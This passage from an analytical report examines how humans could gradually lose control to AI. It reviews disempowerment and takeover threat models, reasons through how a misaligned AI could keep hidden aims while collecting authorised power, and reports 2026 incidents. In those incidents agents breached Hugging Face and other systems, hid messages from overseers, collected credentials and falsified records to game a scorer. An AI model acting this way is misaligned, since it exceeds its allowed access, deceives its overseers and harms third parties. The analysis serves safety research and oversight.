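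Carl Shulman, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, objected that Christiano's wording would make readers think robot armies played no part in either story. Christiano agreed that even the whimper would end in a robot takeover, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because that was when people had their last chances to avoid disaster. His whimper therefore ends much as *AI 2027* does, with an open seizure after people can no longer prevent the disaster.

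In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said revocation (taking back authority, access or resources from AI systems) would then be hard, because people would have no one else to do the work and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Christiano says little about why institutions serve people in the first place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with that question. It argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state both through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't work without their labour and cooperation. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

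Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI could do nearly all of that work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would the share of production meant for consumers. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster competitors. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

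The early signs could be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by two economists, wages rise while automation is partial, then collapse before it is complete. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A society could stay comfortable for years without knowing whether that would last.

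Culture depends on people because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. Harmful ideas can do well, but one that destroyed every community that adopted it would disappear with them. An idea that AI systems could create, pass on and consume wouldn't have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became in early 2023. Companies trained later models on material that included news stories and posts about Sydney, and a few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models behave like it. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

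States need people to pay taxes, run offices and carry weapons. Even a dictator needs people to staff his secret police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace many of these people and help governments predict unrest. It could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI.

AI may make it possible to divide prizes that seemed indivisible, such as an army's obedience. A government can replace soldiers with machines one unit at a time, and each replacement leaves fewer people who could refuse an order. It can replace officials and tax collectors in the same way. This may happen even if the government is only trying to save money.

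### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that using one system to protect people's influence over another, such as by having the state regulate companies, would be enough, because influence can pass between systems in either direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing workers could do the same, and friendlier laws would let them replace more.

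Protecting people in one area can also move the problem to another. The state can support people who lose their wages, but then they depend on the state. It can control AI-made culture that seems harmful, but this gives officials more say over what people believe. Making government more responsive to voters may make it respond to wants that AI-made culture has shaped.

A state that lives on taxes from AI profits shows how this might work. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, including 80 from taxes on people's work and spending. People want a reform that would cost the government 15 a year. If it refuses, their strikes and protests will halve the taxes they pay, which would cost it 40 a year. So the government agrees to the reform.

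Now suppose AI gradually takes over people's work. Their tax payments fall by 5 a year, while taxes on AI profits more than make up the difference. After ten years people pay 30, and a strike would cost the government 15, as much as the reform would. A year later a strike would cost it 12.5, so it can refuse the reform. The eleventh year is like the ten before it, with people's tax payments falling by 5 and total revenue rising.

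By the fourteenth year people pay only 10, so the government would lose 5 in a strike. If it also pays them 60 a year in income support, people have far more to lose from a quarrel than the government does. Kulveit and colleagues make this point without the numbers, which are only an illustration. Redistribution may solve the economic problem while giving the state power over people that it didn't have before.

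The arithmetic leaves out elections, which could still remove the government. Hungarians voted Viktor Orbán out after sixteen years without a tax strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. There would also be fewer people who might enforce an election result if the government ignored it. This is plausible, but it requires AI to have replaced officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers.

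Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. They depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before the AI profits arrived, so Norway may be the better comparison for them. Still, Norway is an incomplete test because oil never removed its need for workers, officials and soldiers.

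### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also describes a gradual loss, but one that ends with a sudden event. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. She calls such a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over the world's resources. She calls it accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

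Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fake evidence have made public debate nearly impossible, and AI-run surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have new ways into important networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

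The cyberattack resembles a last slice because it happens at an identifiable time and completes what earlier damage began. But it doesn't give anyone decisive control, since the attacker would suffer the same collapse. It is also hard to contest in the usual sense, because a government might stop the attack, but society would remain just as fragile, and a different shock could set off the collapse the following year. It would be better to act while the weaknesses are building up. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they learn, together with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

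She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks now spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover from one, because economies largely recovered.

A precedent in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has the same problem. The paper classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many systems involved and no single defining event. Yet its historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares. Traders had handed their work to algorithms over years, so the crash illustrates how gradual dependence can end in a failure that takes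 only minutes. However, prices rebounded within half an hour.

People often discuss Kasirzadeh's scenario together with the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the two end differently. In Kasirzadeh's, society visibly breaks down. In the other, society keeps working and may even look prosperous, but it no longer works for people's benefit. Both accounts suggest looking beyond a single dangerous AI. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about AI risk consider too few of the ways a catastrophe could come about.

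### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences challenges the idea of a quiet decline. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only reinforcing feedback, in which each problem makes the next one worse, and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and policy changes. People in these accounts seem to do little about their own decline.

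He gives several reasons to expect more of a fight:

- People act on what they believe is happening. Depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to displace them may organise before it does.
- AI will create groups with opposed interests. Those who earn their living from it may defend it, while those who lose work or independence may try to stop it.
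- Countries have different laws and traditions, so they are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed or on the same terms. This makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.
- People often resist when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value, though others may become attached to AI companions and take their side.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect a technological one. If enough people believed a warning about gradual disempowerment, they might prevent the disempowerment. Small steps don't normally provoke a strong response, but the warning could provoke one before AI had taken any decisive power.

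His description of the two papers is too harsh. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance, and she asks how to detect the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. They also propose restrictions on AI, such as compulsory human oversight and higher taxes on AI revenue, although they expect these to be stopgaps. Christiano's story also includes reform movements and cautious governments. But these authors doubt that the resistance would last.

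Fearon's bargaining model helps clarify the disagreement. In the model, a defender eventually stops conceding if its chances of winning a fight fall more slowly than its holdings. Jedlička gives good reasons to think people would become more determined as they lost influence. But they would also need enough power to act on that determination, and the argument for gradual disempowerment is that they would lose that power too.

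The history he cites doesn't settle this. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rural workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but he grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers later gained political rights partly because states needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Past resistance to technology has always come from people the economy still needed, so it is weak evidence of what people could achieve if the economy no longer needed them.

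Reactions to AI up to 2026 are a weak test for the same reason. Jedlička lists hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and union action such as the Hollywood writers' 2023 campaign for rules on AI use. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones were, but concedes that the protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

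These reactions refute the idea that people would do nothing, but they don't show that anyone can reverse the trend. Most of them concern jobs or dangerous systems, as did the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 after safety incidents. Few people have yet had to choose between keeping their influence and a large, obvious benefit from AI. A better test would be whether a major economy kept people in important jobs for many years after AI could do the work more cheaply, while its rivals switched to AI.

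Kulveit and colleagues fear that such an economy would be outcompeted, so the most powerful countries would be those whose citizens had the least influence. Christiano's cautious governments fail for the same reason. But a country can fall behind and still govern itself, as many small countries do. Competition would end its independence only if stronger countries coerced it or it could no longer afford to defend itself. Neither seems unlikely if the gap became very large, but this is a further step in the argument, and people could foresee much of it.

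Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before unrest broke out without warning. In that case people would have to be the ones to escalate, by disrupting an economy that was feeding them in order to change who controlled it. If they waited until AI ran the police and the army, they might start the only open confrontation in the whole process and lose it.

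### What a planning AI would still need

Gradual disempowerment is plausible largely because each step benefits whoever takes it. A manager automates a department to save money, and a minister automates an office to shorten queues. Nobody has to deceive them, and there is no plot for an investigator to find. The process avoids the main difficulty of salami tactics, which is judging how large a slice the other side will accept.

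The drawback for an AI that wants power is that nobody is directing the process. Suppose ten groups of AI systems with different aims each end up with a tenth of the influence that people once had. People have passed the point of no return, but no group has decisive control, because the other nine could still act together against it.

A misaligned AI planning to gain power would need the influence that people lose to pass to itself or to systems that shared its aims. It could take advantage of decisions people were already making, which might be much easier than persuading them to make new ones. But it would have to steer some of those decisions towards itself and away from its rivals, which would leave evidence that an undirected process would not. Christiano, Kulveit and Kasirzadeh give reasons to think that people could lose control without a seizure, but they do not show that an AI could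 arrange for that control to pass to itself.

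## A misaligned AI that gains only through authorised steps

A misaligned AI that steered people's decisions in its own favour would be hardest to catch if it never took anything without permission. People would grant or sell it each new power, or delegate work to it, for ordinary reasons such as saving money. An investigator who checked each power would find that somebody had approved it.

### Why people would keep agreeing

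Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that developers might voluntarily release a powerful AI, or even put it in charge of a large company, although stories about AI takeover often assume that developers want to confine the AI and that it wants to get out. Their motive could be profit, pressure from competitors, or confidence that the AI is safe. He also considers criminals, people with philosophical reasons for freeing an AI, and people desperate enough to try anything, but profit and confidence could persuade careful people too.

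An AI could also be in control while still officially confined. Sotala imagines one that only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. A manager who follows the advice and fails can say that anyone would have done the same, an excuse they lose if they overrule it.

Competition adds to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that regulation may accidentally add to it too, because employers must follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance for human workers but face few similar rules for AI systems. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, says that people have more reason to turn over control to AI systems as those systems make up more of the economy.

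*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between the affordances and the permissions that people give an AI. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as access to a social media site. Permissions are what it may do with them, such as reading posts but not publishing any. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task. They doubt that this restraint will last, because restrictions make an AI less useful and the gains from lifting them will grow as AI improves.

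The rule has another weakness if people apply it to one permission at a time. An AI that takes on more useful tasks will need more permissions, and each request can pass the test. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this by also recommending a review of how failures might spread between connected systems. Such a review would consider everything the AI could already do, which a decision about a single permission might not.

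However, an AI cannot get everything by consent. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google willingly follows the advice of a strategy AI and grows too powerful for society to stop. Its competitors have not agreed to anything, and the AI secretly sabotages their AI projects. An AI that took only authorised steps would have to outcompete its rivals or wait for their owners to adopt it too.

### Control can be gone before anyone takes over

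Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that the important date is the point of no return, not the day an AI takes over. He defined the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. This could come years before any AI has political control.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the only AI systems are weak and narrow, but they are spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In another, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk from AI seriously. In both cases, people lose their chance to change course at a time when no AI could take over by force. Kokotajlo also argues, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, that takeover might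 happen before economic growth accelerates, so growth figures could be a poor warning.

The point of no return comes at different times for different actors. A government that can close data centres will reach it later than researchers who can only publish warnings. It also may not fall on a single day. Kokotajlo allows that influence could fade over several years, or that the loss might already have begun. Even afterwards, people would have to estimate when a determined government could last have succeeded, and they might disagree as much as historians do about Stalin.

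An AI may also need less power than the usual scenarios assume. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is enough for complete world domination. Sotala defines a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, as advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means at least ten million deaths. He introduced this threshold partly because an AI that tried to take over and failed could still do terrible damage. He also thinks an AI might turn against its creators just to gain more autonomy and protect itself from stronger AIs.

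A major strategic advantage might be enough for decisive control if removing the AI would then do too much harm. For example, a small state with nuclear weapons cannot conquer its neighbours, but they will hesitate to invade it. However, a threat deters only people who know about it, and an AI that revealed one would show that it was dangerous. People's dependence on the AI would protect it better, because they would already know what they would lose by removing it and would not see this as a threat.

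### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues wanted to know what other researchers mean by losing control of AI. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They classify scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three degrees:

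- A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a threshold the US government used in 2011 for events of national importance.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction.

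An AI that gained power only through authorised steps would be hard to place on this scale. It might be extremely difficult to remove and yet have done no harm so far, which would mean high persistence and low severity. Stix and colleagues could not have found such a case, because they used the same damage estimate for both measures. They suggest that future research look at cases where persistence and severity differ, and they leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

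Their idea of a "state of vulnerability" fits this AI better. They say that society is in this state once an AI has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. People could create this state themselves by giving an AI broad permissions in important systems. Loss of control might then be "suspended". For example, the AI might be accumulating resources without having caused any harm, and people might not know whether a loss of control was coming or what was holding it back.

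Stix and colleagues think that society will probably reach this state and that most paths from it eventually lead to a loss of control, because the risk returns every time an AI's abilities or uses change. A 1 percent chance each year would add up to about 40 percent over fifty years. But if the chance started at 1 percent and people halved it every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. Their argument shows that people would have to keep making AI safer, which may be very hard, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

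Direct evidence that a current AI would seek power is limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. They considered only AI that actively resists oversight and left out passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until these become too complex or opaque to oversee.

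An AI that gained power through authorised steps would not need every ability that Uuk and colleagues examined. For example, it would not have to copy itself to other computers, an ability on which the two studies have conflicting results. It would probably have to hide its aims. Uuk and colleagues found the broadest support for strategic deception among the eight properties they assessed, but they say it remains unclear whether models in the deception experiments pursue a goal or repeat patterns that artificial prompts bring out.

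### When revocation stops being worthwhile

Suppose people think there is a 5 percent chance that an AI is misaligned, and that they would lose 1,000 by leaving a misaligned AI in place. Revocation would then save them 50 on average. In the first year it costs only 10, because they can still do the AI's work themselves. They rely on the AI a little more each year, so the cost rises by 10 a year and reaches 100 in the tenth. (All these numbers are invented.)

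On people's current estimate, revocation stops being worthwhile in the fifth year, when its cost reaches 50. The AI need not gain any new authority or do different work on the day this happens.

The AI's control is still provisional. If new evidence in the tenth year raises the chance of misalignment to 20 percent, revocation is worth 200, which makes it worthwhile again. The loss from revoking is now ten times what it was at the start, but people can still recover.

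The more revocation costs, the more evidence people need to justify it. In the first year a 1 percent chance of misalignment is enough, but by the tenth year the chance has to be 10 percent. The point of no return comes when people can no longer get evidence strong enough to justify the cost. If the best available tests could never raise their estimate above 20 percent, that point would come when the cost passed 200, in the twentieth year if the trend continued. It might come earlier if revocation could fail. With a 40 percent chance of success, revocation would be worth only 80 even if the estimate rose to 20 percent, which is less than the 100 it costs in the tenth year.

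On these numbers, people should have revoked the AI's authority in the first year, when giving up 10 would have avoided an expected loss of 50. They might not have, because whoever decides bears only part of the loss. A company that would bear a tenth of it would avoid an expected loss of only 5, so it will not give up 10. A government that counted everyone's losses would, but it would have to understand the danger and have authority over the company.

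A company might also doubt that acting alone would help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that a pause by one AI company would only change who leads. It wants a verifiable international system for slowing or pausing development. Similarly, if a competitor's AI would take over the work and is just as likely to be misaligned, the company would lose 10 by revoking and leave the danger almost unchanged.

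People can also try to keep the cost of revocation down. Suppose they expect a thorough investigation in the tenth year, with a one-in-four chance of raising their estimate to 20 percent and a three-in-four chance of clearing the AI completely. If revocation costs 100 by then, revoking after a bad result gains them 100, so the investigation is worth 25 on average. If they have kept trained staff and older systems ready, so that revocation costs only 40, revoking gains them 160 and the investigation is worth 40. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 15 for these preparations.

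If revocation without the preparations would mean a loss of 250, the investigation alone is worth nothing, because people would leave the AI in place even after bad news. Research that detects misalignment is therefore much less useful to people who have lost the ability to act on its findings.

### When people have to make the last move

An AI that had become this hard to remove could keep its position without doing anything further, while people would have to escalate to remove it. They might meet to discuss revoking its authority and decide not to, but control would not change hands on the day of that meeting.

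Or people might try to take back control and fail. A government might order an AI out of the banking system, find that payments had stopped, and restore its access a week later. People would by then have already lost control, though they might remember that week as the time they lost it. The AI need not resist, because customers, shareholders and allied governments might all demand its return.

But if people were willing to accept the disruption, the revocation would succeed unless the AI resisted, and resisting would be the kind of open act it had avoided so far. The AI can therefore keep control through authorised steps alone only while people think removing it would be too disruptive.

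People's estimate of the danger might change if the AI used its power for its own ends. In the example, if they were certain that it was misaligned, revoking its power would be worth 1,000 to them, so they would accept losing 100 to do it. To keep them unsure, the AI would have to keep doing the work they wanted and pursue its own aims only in ways that looked normal, so it could use little of its power for those aims. It could act openly only when removing it would mean losing more than 1,000, or when an attempt to remove it would be very unlikely to work.

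Whether an AI could ever reach that stage depends partly on what it wants. If it wanted a tenth of the world's electricity for a project that people thought worthless, they might find out and still tolerate it, because removing the AI would do more damage. But if its aims would kill everyone, people who knew this would accept almost any disruption to stop it. Dependence alone would not protect such an AI, so it would have to hide its aims until any attempt to remove it was almost sure to fail.

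An AI might gain lasting control through authorised steps alone if people could live with its aims. Otherwise, its control would be only provisional until it was strong enough to defeat its opponents. But this assumes that people can recognise good evidence and act on it together. If they relied on the AI to interpret the evidence, or if those who profited from the AI could block a decision, the AI might be able to use its power safely much earlier.

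Companies also replace their models often, which would make it harder for one AI to build up power. The new model takes over the old one's work and permissions, so a misaligned AI loses its position even if nobody suspects it. It benefits in the long run only if its successors share its aims. That might happen without any plan, because similar training could produce the same flaw again. But if each model had different aims, AI systems as a group could become impossible to remove even though no single AI kept control for long.

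### Four possible jumps

Fearon's result that a rival may concede everything without a fight holds only if no small gain sharply changes the odds of winning. An AI might face such a change in at least four places.

Owners can delegate hiring, purchasing and budgets to an AI separately, so it could run most of a company without gaining legal ownership, which looks indivisible because a court has to decide who owns a company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may even "effectively own themselves". The owner would keep the right to dismiss the AI, but that right would be of little use if nobody else could run the company. A law that allowed AI systems to own property would be a public step that legislators could block, but an AI might have little need for such a law.

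An AI could also gain command of armed forces gradually as machines replaced soldiers, but a decision to use nuclear weapons is harder to divide into small steps. AI systems could still take over most of the analysis of warnings and the choice of options, leaving a commander with formal authority but only a few minutes to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

Even so, a small force that obeyed only people might occupy a data centre or cut off its electricity. The chance of stopping an AI could therefore fall abruptly when a government disbanded or automated the last such force. Other countries would have their own forces, and an AI could not gain control of those just because one government trusted it. Armed force is therefore one of the more likely areas for a visible and contestable step, provided that governments treat the last human-controlled units as important.

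Control over computing power and electricity is much easier to divide. People can let an AI choose suppliers, schedule work and manage security without giving it everything at once. They would still have physical access to the machines and could disconnect a data centre whatever its software did, though this would do more harm as hospitals and banks came to depend on the same data centres. An AI would also need human workers to maintain power stations until machines could do the job. It could gradually stop needing those workers, but people could probably see this happening, because factories and large numbers of robots are hard to hide.

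Authority over training and shutdown may be the most important of the four, because whoever holds it can change the AI's aims. Formally, someone either has this authority or does not, but people decide whether to retrain or withdraw a model based on tests that AI systems can design and interpret. Stalin used appointments to influence the congresses that judged him. A company might similarly keep the same safety committee for years while the committee got more and more of its information from the systems it was judging.

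This authority is also relatively easy to protect, because it requires few people. A company or regulator could maintain a team that examined models without the models' help and had the power to withdraw them. To remove this obstacle, an AI would need somebody to abolish the team or change its rules. That would be a discrete step, and people could contest it if they heard about it in time. But without support from those who depended on the AI, the team's decision to withdraw a model might not last.

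None of the four has to produce a jump, but armed force and shutdown authority could if people kept part of each out of AI control. A gradual path might also end suddenly because, as Sotala noted in 2016, an AI that had slowly gained a great deal of power could still find a way to become far more powerful all at once.

### How much work people delegate now

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own work it delegates to AI. Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web, and does so quickly enough that human review has become the bottleneck. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also described progress on a test of whether AI can reproduce published research from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

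In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

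The company compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may end up rating work done by AI. The index also measures work rather than authority. A model can write nearly all of a company's code while people still decide what to build and whether to replace the model.

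People rely on AI for much of the supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 in total. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases.

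Few other companies could check so many actions, and Anthropic says it designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. But people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and automated systems choose which ones. The low rate of blocked decisions may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour, and the figures don't show which.

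They also don't show how hard it would be to stop using Claude. The Dispatches opinion article *AI and Its Discontents* predicts that the Trump administration will have to give way in a dispute over AI contracts because the government and its suppliers depend so heavily on Claude. If so, ordinary business decisions can make a system too difficult to remove, without the AI having planned anything. But the government could probably replace Claude with a competitor's model much more easily than it could do without AI. The difficulty of removing AI altogether is harder to judge from 2026, because companies paused some of their most capable systems that year but not all of them at once.

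## The AI incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into several computer systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in response. As far as anyone knows, none of the agents was trying to gain lasting power. But people can contest an AI's last slice of power only if they notice it in time and can still take back the AI's authority, and the incidents give some evidence about both conditions.

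### How long discovery took

| Act | Discovery | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic paused some work and later resumed most of it |
| May: breaches during tests of Google's Gemini | By September | September | Public confirmation |
| 18 June: unauthorised access to a Medicare portal by AI | By 10 September | 10 September, to the government | Notice to the government, 84 days after the access |
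| 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 and 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| 20 September: an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training | Probably the same day | 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |

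The first three delays are long. At least three months passed between Anthropic's earliest breach and its announcement, and almost as long passed before the government heard about the Medicare access. A company may have known about a breach well before it told anyone, so these delays are only an upper limit on how long discovery took. But an organisation can't respond to a breach until it learns of it, even if the company already knows.

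The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the best documented of the five. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July still did not know that the agents had a message board.

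On 27 June, a monitoring tool gave another warning when it flagged agents looking for weaknesses in their test environment. OpenAI assumed this was part of the test and carried on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), a report on a lawsuit California later brought against the company. The assumption was reasonable, because the agents were being tested on their ability to exploit security flaws.

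On 4 July the agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services. The company removed the access it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own network on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already ended the attack, and 68 days had passed since the agents' first note.

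OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, but did not run them on this test. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

Other discoveries led to a quicker response. On 28 July the UK government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

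Many acts were discovered only when people searched old records. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and had said the review would take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as the most serious case it had found.

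California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the public heard about only some of these incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that, by the state's count, the company had made only 27 of these cases public. Many of the others may have been minor, but outsiders could not easily check.

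### What the agents wanted

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the July attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

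The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers days earlier and passed.

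OpenAI's figures support this account. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93 percent were among those 198.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wherever Wijk and colleagues could see an agent's reasoning about this, the agent was trying to fool the scorer rather than its overseers, which would have been alarming. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion took a similarly mild view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

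The attack should therefore not be read as a failed bid for power, but it does bear on some of the assumptions behind takeover scenarios. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of behaviour. In this case, an aim as limited as a test score led the agents to break into another company's servers.

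The agents also cooperated better than one might have expected. Richard Ngo had doubted that AI systems with influence could coordinate against people, but some of these agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. They shared an obstacle and probably had similar training, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of how systems with different aims would behave. They also interfered with each other, and a few refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong.

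The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which matters because a treacherous turn works only if the AI judges its situation correctly. They understood a lot about their test but spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact its private information from their report. They did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had to use AI, which was often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records. Their account of the agents' motive is still fairly convincing, because the agents stated it in reasoning they apparently didn't expect the scorer to read.

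### The pauses, and what resumed

Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. By 18 August, smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says that this run restarted on 28 August.

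Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the start of September it had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause followed the escape of 20 September and covered training and internal use of its most capable models. It ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's figure of 11 days, but California says the pause lasted five. Both agree on when the work resumed, so OpenAI is probably counting from the escape and California from the announcement on 25 September.

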